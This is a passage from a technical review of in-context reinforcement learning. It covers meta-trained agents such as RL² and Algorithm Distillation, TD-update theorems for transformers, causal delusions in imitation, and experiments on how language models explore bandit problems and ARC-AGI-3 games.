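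*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in state-of-the-art language models. The review argues that these violations show an approximation gap and do not refute the theory, because the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training. The theorem supports this argument, but if every deviation can be attributed to a gap of unknown size, the theory yields few predictions about actual models. The violations are also some of the best available evidence that the gap matters.

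A perfect Bayesian mixture over human text might also violate the martingale property. Any model that predicts one token at a time satisfies a weaker rule, that its average prediction after the next toss equals its present prediction for the toss after next. It therefore violates the martingale property only when it gives those two tosses different probabilities of heads. A mixture over human text might do this because text contains many invented sequences of coin tosses, and people who invent them tend to switch between heads and tails too often. The violations therefore show that the models do not treat the data as repeated draws from one fixed source. When a prompt makes clear that the data are such draws, the models are failing to use that information, whatever their prior.

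A trained predictor can also be exactly Bayesian and still adapt badly to what a user wants. In 2025, Genewein and colleagues asked when a prompt can make a Bayesian predictor optimal for a new purpose. If the target is a single task with positive weight in the training distribution, a suitable prompt always exists. For instance, 70 heads and 30 tails would prepare a coin predictor for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. No prompt can do this reliably for a task outside the training distribution. Prompting also usually fails for a mixture of tasks, even if training covered each one. Suppose the new coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. A long prompt of tosses makes the predictor settle on a single bias, so it cannot leave exactly these two possibilities open. Unlike a prompt, further training can replace the prior by changing the weights.

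What a model can learn in context depends on the variety of tasks in its training. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning emerged only when the training data had certain properties, including a wide range of labels and items that tended to occur in bursts. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on several families of functions and found that the models could identify the right family from examples in the input, but only among families seen in training. One would expect the second result from a Bayesian whose prior covers only those families.

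Large language models generalise to many tasks that look new. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes two possible explanations. Internet training data may cover so much that these tasks belong to the training distribution, in which case the Bayesian account applies. Or the tasks may really be new, and the models may succeed because of their architecture's inductive bias, about which the account makes no predictions. Researchers have not been able to tell these explanations apart, because doing so would require identifying which tasks a collection of internet text contains, and nobody has a workable definition of a task for such data.

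## Networks trained to carry out reinforcement learning in context

The networks in the previous section only made predictions, but a reinforcement learner also has to explore. Researchers have therefore trained networks for in-context reinforcement learning, so that they choose better actions as their input includes more past actions and rewards. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a common hypothesis that the forward pass of such agents carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm.

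### Three training recipes

| Recipe | Input during training | Training signal | What the trained network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² (2016) | The network's own actions, observations and rewards over several episodes | Total reward over those episodes | Explores a new task, then uses what it found |
| Algorithm Distillation (2022) | Part of another learner's history | That learner's next action | Improves from episode to episode, as the learner did |
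| Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) | Logged interactions and one state | The best action in that state | Infers good actions from the log |

In RL², an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network to learn new tasks faster than the algorithm itself does. In each round of training, the network acts in a randomly drawn task for several episodes. At each step it receives the latest observation, its last action and the reward, and it keeps its internal state from one episode to the next. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes.

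Training a network to maximize total reward over a long period encourages exploration. In the earlier example, one slot machine pays 0.5 on every pull and another has a 20% chance of always paying 1. The first is better if only one pull counts, but over ten pulls it is better to try the second machine first. Training on many such ten-pull problems therefore favors weights that make the network explore in this way. Mikulik and colleagues, who compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian predictors on coin tosses, also found that meta-trained networks made Bayes-optimal decisions on simple slot-machine problems.

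Google DeepMind's agent AdA is a much larger system of this kind. It trained on a vast set of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that AdA adapts to new tasks within a few episodes, about as fast as people do, whereas conventional agents need millions of steps.

In Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues train a transformer by imitation instead of reward. They first run an existing learning algorithm on many tasks and record everything it does, from its poor early episodes to its competent late ones. They then train the transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from a history that covers several episodes. To predict well, the transformer has to account for how the algorithm's choices improve with experience. In a new task, it starts with an empty context, which gradually fills with its own actions and their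 results.

The training data have to show this improvement. DeepMind's GATO, a single transformer that imitated experts on more than 600 tasks, did worse than specialised systems and could not outperform the experts it imitated. Moeini and colleagues also cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a network with only one episode in its context cannot do better than the policies that produced its data. Kirsch and colleagues found that agents improved faster at test time when the histories in their training data showed faster improvement.

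The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, by Lee and colleagues, is trained to directly predict the action that a very good policy would take in a given state. Its input is that state and a set of interactions from the same task, which may come from a poor policy. With enough training and capacity, the network would give each action the posterior probability that it is the best one. In a problem with a single repeated choice, picking actions with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, so a network that was never trained to explore can still do so. If the network has to act using only the interactions it is given, its performance depends heavily on how good the behaviour in them was. This dependence weakens as the network gathers more interactions of its own.

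### Learning a new task or recognising an old one

Laskin and colleagues tested Algorithm Distillation on slot-machine problems, a search for a hidden goal (Dark Room) and a 3D navigation task (Watermaze). In one slot-machine test, they chose the rewards so that the best policies from training would do badly. Moeini and colleagues report that the transformer's regret was nearly as low as that of standard algorithms that update their parameters. They call this result the first remarkable case of generalisation beyond the training distribution in this field. They also cite Algorithm Distillation as evidence that learned algorithms can need less data than hand-designed ones.

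Moeini and colleagues are more doubtful about early agents trained like RL², which performed well only on tasks similar to those in training. One possible explanation is that such a network identifies the training task most similar to the new one and then acts as if it were in that task. They do not apply this explanation to Algorithm Distillation, but it might apply to any network trained on a limited set of tasks.

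Tests on familiar tasks cannot show whether a network has learned to handle new tasks or only to recognise known ones, because the ideal result of meta-training is a Bayesian mixture over the training tasks, which learns by working out which task it faces. Even the slot-machine test with unfavourable rewards leaves some doubt. Suppose the best of ten numbered machines is odd-numbered in 95% of training tasks but even-numbered in the test. A network that only matches the test to a typical training task will keep choosing odd machines. An exact Bayesian initially gives each even machine a 1% chance of being the best, compared with 10% under a uniform prior. This adds at most 3.3 bits to its regret bound for prediction, so it soon recovers. Success on such a test therefore rules out crude matching, but not Bayesian inference over a broad set of known tasks.

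Other experiments provide stronger evidence that these networks do more than recognise familiar tasks. Kirsch and colleagues created extra training tasks by randomly scrambling how observations and actions reach the network, which makes familiar tasks harder to recognise. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same work by Kirsch and colleagues, a transformer trained only on a simulated four-legged robot adapted in context to other simulated bodies and to balancing a pole.

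It is also unclear whether Algorithm Distillation copies the algorithm that produced its data. Zisman and colleagues trained networks on histories made by adding noise to the actions of a fixed policy and gradually reducing the noise. These histories show rising performance but do not come from a learning algorithm, so the network has no update rule to copy and must improve in some other way. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open problem why recent agents generalise better than early ones.

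### What the theorems cover

Lin, Bai and Mei proved, in Zighem and Vie's summary, that transformers with ReLU attention (a ReLU in place of the softmax) can efficiently implement three near-optimal algorithms in context after supervised training on logged histories. The algorithms are UCB-VI, which adds exploration bonuses to its value estimates; Thompson sampling; and LinUCB, which handles slot-machine problems where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

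Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, claim the first proof for in-context reinforcement learning that training converges to such weights. They study SARSA, an algorithm like Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually took next instead of the best available one. A list of features φ describes each state and action, and the estimated value is the weighted sum w·φ. From n steps of experience, SARSA changes w by

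(α/n) · Σ (r + γ·w·φ′ − w·φ)·φ,

where α is the step size, φ′ describes the next state and action, and the sum covers the n steps. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much better a step turned out than expected. If the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 3 and γ is 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7.

One layer of linear attention can compute this update exactly. The input has one column per step, containing φ, γφ′ and r, and a final column containing w. An attention score is a sum of products, so suitable weights make the score between the final column and a step's column equal to that step's TD error. Each step's value vector is αφ. Multiplying each value vector by its score, summing the results and dividing by n gives the SARSA update. A similar construction works for actor-critic, which updates a policy and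 a value estimate together.

Liang and Lai train the layer to reproduce the correct SARSA update, which ordinary code computes for each batch. They prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast if the weights start close enough to a solution, certain weights start at zero, and the training tasks are varied enough. In experiments on random MDPs, the trained layers had the predicted structure and performed well on new MDPs. But the proof covers only one layer without a softmax, and code outside the network turns w into actions and gathers the next batch. Since SARSA supplies the training targets, the theorem doesn't show that a network would discover such an algorithm from rewards alone.

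The other recent theorems concern policy evaluation, estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn. An agent needs such estimates to improve its policy, but they do not specify how to explore. Wang and colleagues proved that each layer of a linear transformer can perform one TD update. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to ordinary softmax attention. In its construction, a state's estimate changes by a weighted average of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on errors from similar states.

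Because each layer makes one update, depth limits accuracy. In an environment with a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The construction starts at 0, and its estimates after the first three layers are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Each layer removes 10% of the remaining error, so 32 layers reach about 9.7. When γ is 0.99, the true value is 100, and 32 layers reach only about 27.5.

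For environments with several states, the convergence proof requires attention to concentrate on experience from the state whose value the network is estimating. If γ is 0.9, that experience must receive more than 95% of the weight, averaged over a long history. The trajectory must also visit every state. Under these conditions, experience from one state can contribute little to the estimate for another, although allowing such sharing is the main reason to use a similarity measure.

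A chain of thought removes the limit on the number of updates. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) studies a single linear layer that writes its latest estimate of w into the context and reads it back. Each new estimate is the result of one more TD update on the same data. In the example with γ = 0.99, 459 updates bring the error below 1%. The paper proves that the error falls geometrically until it reaches a floor that depends on the amount of data. Reducing the error further requires more data, since a longer chain of thought no longer helps.

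Both papers also prove that the constructed weights are a global minimum of a training loss, meaning that no other weights achieve a lower loss. Training may still fail to find this minimum. The trained networks in their experiments did develop the predicted weights, but only in small, controlled environments.

A transformer by He and colleagues uses a different nonlinear form of attention, with weights chosen by hand. It can estimate values on several simulated robot-arm tasks with the same weights when one similarity measure suits them all. Every estimate is off by the same constant, so the transformer can still rank states correctly. Like the constructions in the papers on TD updates, it does not choose actions.

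### A learned prior against explicit algorithms

Zighem and Vie give an example in which a trained network learns from fewer episodes than the explicit algorithms. A transformer that reads all 50,000 steps from a thousand 50-step episodes has to compare over a billion pairs of positions. For a small MDP, the table of counts and averages described earlier can replace that history, so Zighem and Vie update the table with ordinary code and train a network to read it.

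Their training recipe has four steps:

- Generate a random MDP with 2 to 32 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which most transitions lead to nearby states in a chain, grid, mesh or random graph.
- Compute its best policy exactly, using the true transitions and rewards.
- Simulate a limited number of visits to each action in each state, and record the results in the table.
- Train the network to output a slightly softened version of the best policy from the table alone.

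The network passes information between states along the observed transitions 20 times, using the same weights each time, so information about a reward can reach states many steps earlier. At test time, the network takes the table as input before each episode and produces a policy for that episode. The code then adds the new experience to the table.

The tests used grids where the agent has to reach the opposite corner, and FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid that has holes and on which the agent sometimes slips. The table gives the median number of episodes, over 12 runs, until the policy's performance got at least 95% of the way from random to optimal and stayed there for eight episodes.

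| Environment | Trained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5×5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

On the larger grid, UCB-VI needed more than three times as many episodes, while the network needed the same number as before. A suitable prior can explain much of this advantage. Suppose an action has two possible results, and a learner has seen one of them once. A Dirichlet prior that starts both counts at 1 predicts the same result again with probability 2/3. If the counts start at 0.05, which fits nearly deterministic environments, the probability is 1.05/1.10, or about 95%. Zighem and Vie's training tasks included many environments of this kind, so their network could learn to rely on a single observation when the rest of the table looked deterministic. UCB-VI must work for the worst MDP of a given size, so its bonuses remain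 large after one visit.

The comparison therefore favours a learner whose training included small grids with sparse rewards. Zighem and Vie did not train the network on the test environments themselves, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how it performs when its prior is wrong. It also performed considerably worse when the number of message-passing rounds was far from the 20 used in training. Slightly more rounds helped, and they chose 24 for the comparison after seeing results on the same test environments. On FrozenLake, the network settled just below the optimum, so it would never have reached a threshold close to 100%.

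When it had only logged data and could not explore, the network was competitive with VI-LCB, a conservative algorithm related to UCB-VI, even though the researchers had tuned VI-LCB for FrozenLake. Zighem and Vie expect the network to transfer poorly from problems with about 50 states to problems with 500, and the table is no longer enough if the agent cannot observe the full state. Their result shows that a learned prior can beat a general-purpose algorithm on small problems that suit the prior, but an explicit program still handles the counting and memory.

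### Causal delusions

Imitation can fail in a way that better prediction does not prevent. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. An expert knows which is better and plays it on 90% of turns. A model trains on many records of the expert's play. Each machine is the better one in half of the records, but the records contain no label showing which one it is.

As a predictor, the model should treat the expert's choices as evidence about which machine is better. If the expert plays A, the odds that A is better rise from 1:1 to 9:1. When the model plays by sampling from its own predictions, its first choice is equally likely to be either machine. If that choice is A, the model treats it as if the expert had made it and again raises the odds to 9:1, although the choice was random and contained no information about the machines.

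The payouts cannot correct this mistake. Each time the model plays A, its odds that A is better rise by a factor of 9, while a failure to pay out lowers them by a factor of only 1.5. After ten plays of A with four payouts, the payouts alone put the probability that A is better at 31%, but the model also counts its own ten choices as evidence and assigns a probability of almost 100%. In nearly half of these games, it settles on the worse machine and plays it about 90% of the time.

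Pedro Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They can occur when something hidden from the model, here the expert's knowledge, influenced the actions in the training data. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices made from outside the system that the model is trying to infer. The weight of each hypothesis then changes only with the observations:

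new weight ∝ prior weight × Π P(observation | history, action).

An ordinary Bayesian update would also multiply by the probability of each action under the hypothesis. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) had already stated the rule that omits this factor. In the example, playing A leaves the odds at 1:1, and they fall to 1:1.5 if A doesn't pay out. The model keeps trying both machines until the payouts show which is better, and ends up playing about as well as the expert.

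A network can learn this update if training separates the actions it reads from the actions it should imitate. *Shaking the foundations* proposes that the network choose its own actions while a teacher indicates what the expert would have done in the same position. The history then contains the network's actions, which reveal nothing about the expert's hidden knowledge, and the expert's actions are used only as training targets.

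The three recipes described earlier differ in how well they meet this condition. RL² avoids the problem because the network chooses its own actions throughout training and has no hidden information. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict the actions of a teacher with knowledge of the task, but those actions are targets and not part of the input. It avoids delusions as long as the policy that produced the log also had no hidden information. Zighem and Vie's network avoids them too, because the number of visits in its training tables does not depend on which actions are good.

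In Algorithm Distillation, the original learner bases its actions only on its own experience. If the transformer's context contains all of that experience, the actions provide no further information about the task. But the context may cover only the last few episodes of a much longer history. The learner's actions then also reflect discoveries from episodes outside the context, and the transformer may learn to treat actions as evidence of those discoveries. When the transformer later chooses its own actions, it can wrongly treat its early guesses as the same kind of evidence. A longer context reduces this risk.

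*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues that robust agency requires training with online interaction or active learning. Such training reliably breaks the link between actions and hidden knowledge, but it is not always needed to avoid this particular error. *Shaking the foundations* states that ordinary conditioning is harmless when there are no hidden common causes, so logs from an uninformed policy can be enough. Such logs may still lack the experience the network needs to find a good policy.

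*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the remedy to universal induction. Its ideal agent has a prior over programs that generate complete interactions, both the actions and the world's responses. The agent updates the programs' weights only on the responses. To act, it draws a program according to the current weights and does what that program would do next. It treats rewards as observations, like demonstrations and spoken instructions, and does not need a fixed reward function.

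The agent's target is the action that the world, for example a human demonstrator, would have produced in its place. Ortega considers a setting where the agent sometimes observes this action and sometimes has to supply it. He proves that the total divergence between the agent's actions and the target actions is finite, so large deviations occur only finitely often. If the target is always a single definite action, the expected number of mistakes is also finite. This resembles Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction, but it concerns imitation along the history that actually occurs. An agent that perfectly imitates a poor demonstrator satisfies the guarantee but earns little reward.

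No computer can run the agent exactly, and no experiment has yet tested the proposal. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes adapting meta-training to the new rule as straightforward in principle. In practice, the network would need an environment or simulator to act in during training, which a fixed collection of text or recorded behaviour does not provide.

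## How language models explore and learn from reward

The agents in the previous section explore because their designers trained them to. An ordinary language model learns from text, so any skill at exploring has to come from that text or from later fine-tuning. Researchers often test this skill on bandit problems, which are slot-machine problems like those in earlier sections. Each machine is called an arm.

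### One unlucky pull

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and arm B on 40%, and both give 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the higher average reward so far. If A gives 0 on its first pull and B gives 1, the learner never pulls A again, because A's average stays at 0 while B's can fall but never reach 0. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

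An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a simpler relative of UCB-VI, adds a bonus to each average. In a common version, an arm that the learner has pulled n times out of t pulls in total gets the score

average + √(2 ln t / n).

An arm's bonus shrinks when the learner pulls that arm and slowly grows when it pulls others. In the table, arm A fails on its only pull, and arm B succeeds once and then fails twice.

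| Pulls so far | B's record | Score of A | Score of B | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 1.18 | 2.18 | B |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.48 | 1.55 | B |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 1.67 | 1.29 | A |

The rule returns to A on the fifth pull. Even if B had given a reward every time, the rule would have returned to A on the seventh. Because ln t grows without limit, the rule never permanently stops pulling any arm.

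An exploration failure occurs when a learner stops gathering the evidence that would show that another action is better, so playing for longer doesn't help. Such failures can be hard to detect from the average reward, because a greedy learner often settles on the better action by luck.

### Early tests on bandits

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without further training. The main task was a bandit problem with five arms, usually played for 100 rounds. One arm gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. In each round, the model read a description of the problem and the history so far, then chose an arm. The researchers compared the models with UCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule.

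They varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs:

- The arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The description was neutral or hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was a list of all past rounds or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first.

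Total reward is a poor measure over only 100 rounds. Telling a 60% arm from a 40% arm with reasonable confidence takes about 50 pulls of each, but 100 rounds allow only 20 pulls for each of five arms. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, although in half of its ten runs it never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds. In some of the other runs, it had settled on the best arm very early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted what they call suffix failures, runs in which the learner never picks the best arm after a given round. When they extended the same test to 500 rounds, more than 60% of the runs were suffix failures, and the reward was clearly lower than that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

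GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave probabilities instead of naming an arm, it avoided suffix failures but kept choosing all the arms at similar rates, making little use of what it had found.

Only one combination avoided both failures on the main problem. It used GPT-4 with buttons, the hint about exploration, the summarised history and a chain of thought, with no randomness in the model's output. The researchers ran it for 200 rounds and compared it with the same prompt using the full history. In the table, a reward of 0 corresponds to always playing a 40% arm and 1 to always playing the 60% arm.

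| Learner | Runs without the best arm in the last 100 rounds | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, full history | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 3% | 0.54 |

The successful version rarely stopped choosing the best arm altogether, but by round 200 it had collected less reward than the greedy rule. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect it to converge on the best arm over more rounds because it behaved much like Thompson sampling. On an easier problem, with four arms that gave a reward either 75% or 25% of the time, GPT-4 did well with most prompts, largely by acting greedily.

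The button labels give no information about the payouts, so a model can find the best button only from the rewards. It may still have learned how to explore from texts about bandit algorithms, and the hint could prompt it to draw on them. The summary matters because ordinary code produced it, as it did for Zighem and Vie's network. With five arms, the code only has to count and average. With many arms, or many situations with different best arms, each count stays small and separate averages give little information. Someone then has to design a better summary, which is part of the learning problem.

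*LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) studied contextual bandits, in which each round begins with a description and the best action depends on it. The bandits came from text-classification tasks. In one, the model reads a bank customer's question, picks one of 77 labels, and learns only whether that label was right. When the context simply held all past rounds, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights ended up choosing from the same few labels for almost every input.

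The first version of the paper attributed this to the models' inability to explore and their difficulty in using negative feedback. The researchers corrected both with code that built a new context for each question from a random tenth of the past rounds and left out all wrong answers. Accuracy on the bank questions rose from 17.2% to 66.0%. A later version reported that the random contexts mainly made progress steadier and were not essential. Models also learned when the context held all the correct answers and the researchers made the model's output more random. Models with 500 million to 72 billion weights all improved, but the smaller ones levelled off at lower accuracies.

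Leaving out the wrong answers loses little information at first. With 150 equally likely labels, finding out that a guess is right provides 7.2 bits, whereas finding out that it is wrong provides about 0.01 bits. But the filter also changes the model's task, because code outside the model interprets the rewards. The model's context contains only correct examples, so it can use ordinary in-context learning.

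The model can also infer a lot from label names such as "declined transfer", which helps explain why it started at 17.2% when random guessing would score 1.3%. Monea and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with arbitrary numbers. On a task with 150 labels, Llama improved from 0.8% to 27.6%, which they describe as a modest gain, and it did not improve without information about rewards. Because the numbers were arbitrary, the model must have learned the labels from the rewards.

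### The gap between knowing and doing

An agent may explore too little because it doesn't know a good strategy or because it doesn't follow the one it knows. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The models played bandit problems with 5, 10 or 20 arms for 50 rounds each.

The most common problem was greediness. With ten arms and a chain of thought, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best arm they had found. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

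The smallest model also tended to copy earlier actions. Schmied and colleagues gave it artificial histories in which the last action appeared up to 100 times in a row. After many repetitions, it chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time but behaved greedily. Imitation learning produces a similar copying bias, so the researchers suspect this one comes from training to predict text.

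In the test of knowing and doing, the largest model had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score, and act on the result. The calculation identified the correct arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a greedy choice, taking the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. A choice counts as greedy only when the highest-scoring arm overall is untried, so the gap between calculation and action consists largely of the model avoiding untried arms even when its calculation favours them.

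In another test, code made the models try every arm once before they could choose freely. This helped more than any other change, and the largest model came close to UCB. These models can apparently use reward information fairly well once they have it, but they do not collect enough.

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote a chain of thought and chose an arm, and the training algorithm adjusted their weights to favor reasoning and choices that earned more reward. Regret fell for both models. The smallest model's coverage of ten arms rose to about 50%, and to about 70% when it also received an extra reward for each untried arm it chose. It became less likely to repeat an action after a short run of that action, but it still repeated actions after long runs. A model fine-tuned without a chain of thought barely matched the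 original model's performance with one.

The training bandits came from a pool of 512 with different rewards, to keep the model from memorising which arm was best. Fine-tuning improved how the model explored, but it still had to find the best arm from the rewards in its context. The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest model on tic-tac-toe, where the weights can store the strategy itself. Its average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and against a strong search algorithm it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. It needed a list of legal moves to play this well.

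All of these models were small by current standards, and 50 rounds are too few for a fair test with 20 arms. UCB spends its first 20 pulls trying each arm once, so a greedy model can be ahead at round 50 and still do worse in the long run. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB with 20 arms, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the small number of rounds.

Language models showed similar weaknesses in tasks where actions change the state of the environment. Ruoss and colleagues introduced the LMAct benchmark in 2024, and Paglieri and colleagues introduced BALROG, which tests language models on games. According to Schmied and colleagues, the models in both studies did poorly in environments common in reinforcement learning, such as grid worlds and Atari games, and both teams attribute this to a gap between knowing what to do and doing it. In tic-tac-toe, leading models of the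 time barely beat an opponent that moved at random. Explanations of tic-tac-toe are easy to find in ordinary text, so the models probably failed to use what they knew about the game. The results are weaker evidence about whether the models could have learned the game from rewards.

### Dividing the work with an explicit algorithm

Another way to make a language model explore is to train it on the choices of a bandit algorithm. Schmied and colleagues generated 32,000 runs of UCB on different bandits, or 1.6 million choices, and trained the smallest Gemma model to reproduce them. Its regret became comparable to UCB's, whether or not the examples included a written calculation. The trained model learns from the rewards in its context, but it acquired its exploration rule by imitating an explicit algorithm, as in Algorithm Distillation. The test runs were also 50 rounds long, the same as the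 training runs, so they don't show whether the model would keep exploring after 5,000 rounds, when UCB's bonus would still make it retry a neglected arm.

Other systems run part of the algorithm in code and let the model act. In the test where the models had to try every arm, code handled the initial exploration and the model chose afterwards. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' successful prompt, code kept the counts and the model decided how to explore. Monea and colleagues describe a system by Nie and colleagues that also tracks the statistics UCB needs and prompts or fine-tunes a model to use them.

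The opposite division of labor uses the language model only to estimate rewards and leaves the decision to code. Suppose a newspaper has two headlines for a story, and a model estimates that 60% of readers would click on the first and 30% on the second. The newspaper treats each estimate as if it came from ten earlier readers, which gives 6 clicks and 4 non-clicks for the first headline and 3 and 7 for the second. A Thompson sampler then draws a plausible click rate for each headline from these counts and shows the headline with the higher draw. At the start, it picks the second headline about 8% of the time. A greedy learner with the same estimates would show only the first until its estimated rate fell below 30%.

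If the model was wrong and only 30% of readers click on the first headline, the estimate will fall to about (6 + 12)/(10 + 40) = 36% after 40 readers. By then, the sampler will often be trying the second headline. The mistaken belief delays learning but does not prevent it, because the code keeps exploring and counting new clicks.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* prompted several projects on such combinations. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) combines language models with bandit algorithms, and *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) treats exploring and exploiting as separate jobs that a model might do. In the newspaper example, the model contributes prior knowledge and the bandit algorithm learns from reward. This can be useful when there are a thousand possible headlines, because UCB alone would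 have to try each of them at least once. But the combined system can succeed even if the language model learns nothing from the clicks.

### Improvement on familiar tasks

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that ordinary language models can learn from rewards by themselves. They repeatedly give a model the same task, along with all its earlier attempts and a numerical reward for each. They also instruct it to try something different, to improve on its best attempts, or to choose which of these to do. The model's weights do not change, and their code keeps failures in the context, whereas Monea and colleagues' code removes them.

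One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 2 × (3 + 4 + 5). GPT-4.1 attempted 100 such problems up to 50 times each. The table shows the share of problems it solved at least once.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with a short chain of thought | 6% |
| One attempt with a long chain of thought | 47% |
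| Up to 50 independent attempts | 49% |
| Repeated attempts with written self-criticism (Self-Refine) | 47% |
| Repeated attempts with rewards, model decides when to explore | 84% |
| Repeated attempts with rewards, alternating instructions | 90% |

GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself, without receiving the correct answers, by rating each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to give 24. The rewards add no outside information, so the improvement comes from the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic. Writing down the ratings and earlier attempts helps it search better.

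The rewards still made a difference. Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set them all to zero, and also when they showed the model only its last three attempts. When they gave no rewards and always asked for something different, the model did much worse, even when they counted only its best attempt so far, so variety alone does not explain the gain. But always asking the model to improve on its best attempts worked about as well as the two main versions, which suggests that deliberate exploration was not crucial.

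In a creative-writing task, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs that ended with given sentences. An automatic judge preferred its text to Reflexion's, a method based on written self-reflection, in 59% of cases, and to the best of many independent attempts in 94%. GPT-4.1 again supplied the rewards during the task. The ICLR 2026 version of *Reward Is Enough* adds two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and reports gains over similar baselines there.

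ScienceWorld provides a better test of learning from outside feedback. It has 30 simulated science experiments, such as growing an apple by cross-pollination, and the environment gives a reward for each subgoal the agent completes. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 improved over repeated attempts and ended about 20% ahead of the other methods. Since the environment sets the subgoals, the model can learn from the rewards which of its actions count toward them. The model also already knows a lot about apples and pollination, whereas an algorithm such as Q-learning would need very many trials to make up for not having that knowledge.

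Song and colleagues chose tasks that need knowledge of mathematics, science and language because language models excel at them. They acknowledge that language models still do worse than explicit algorithms on bandits, even with outside help. Their results therefore suggest that a model can learn from reward when it already has a good idea of what a solution might look like, which it doesn't have in a bandit task with coloured buttons.

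### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, removes much of this advantage. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid and comes without instructions. The player has to learn by acting what the controls do and what the goal is, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), which applies program induction to such environments, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the organisers run tests, and 55 private ones for a competition. Because most of the games are unpublished, a model can't easily know their rules in advance, although it can still use experience of other games to decide what to try.

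A preview contest in 2025 had only six games, three of them private. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the contest ranked entries by the number of levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Each run could last eight hours at up to ten actions per second, which allowed 96,000 actions for each of the three private games, enough for a small network to train while it played. A language model that took ten seconds over each action would have had only 960 per game. The rules therefore favoured fast learners, even if they made many mistakes.

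The full benchmark, released in March 2026, penalises such mistakes heavily. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions an agent takes both to learn the rules and to carry out a plan. To score a level, it divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the agent's number and squares the result. If the human took 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores 25% for that level. If it takes 200, it scores 1%, so an agent could finish every level and still have a total close to zero. The score for a level can reach 115%, but the total for a game cannot exceed 100%, and later levels count for more.

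The best score by a leading language model at the release was 0.50%. Part of the difficulty may have been reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being given the rules. People also lost the efficiency advantage they have on the original games. However, the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

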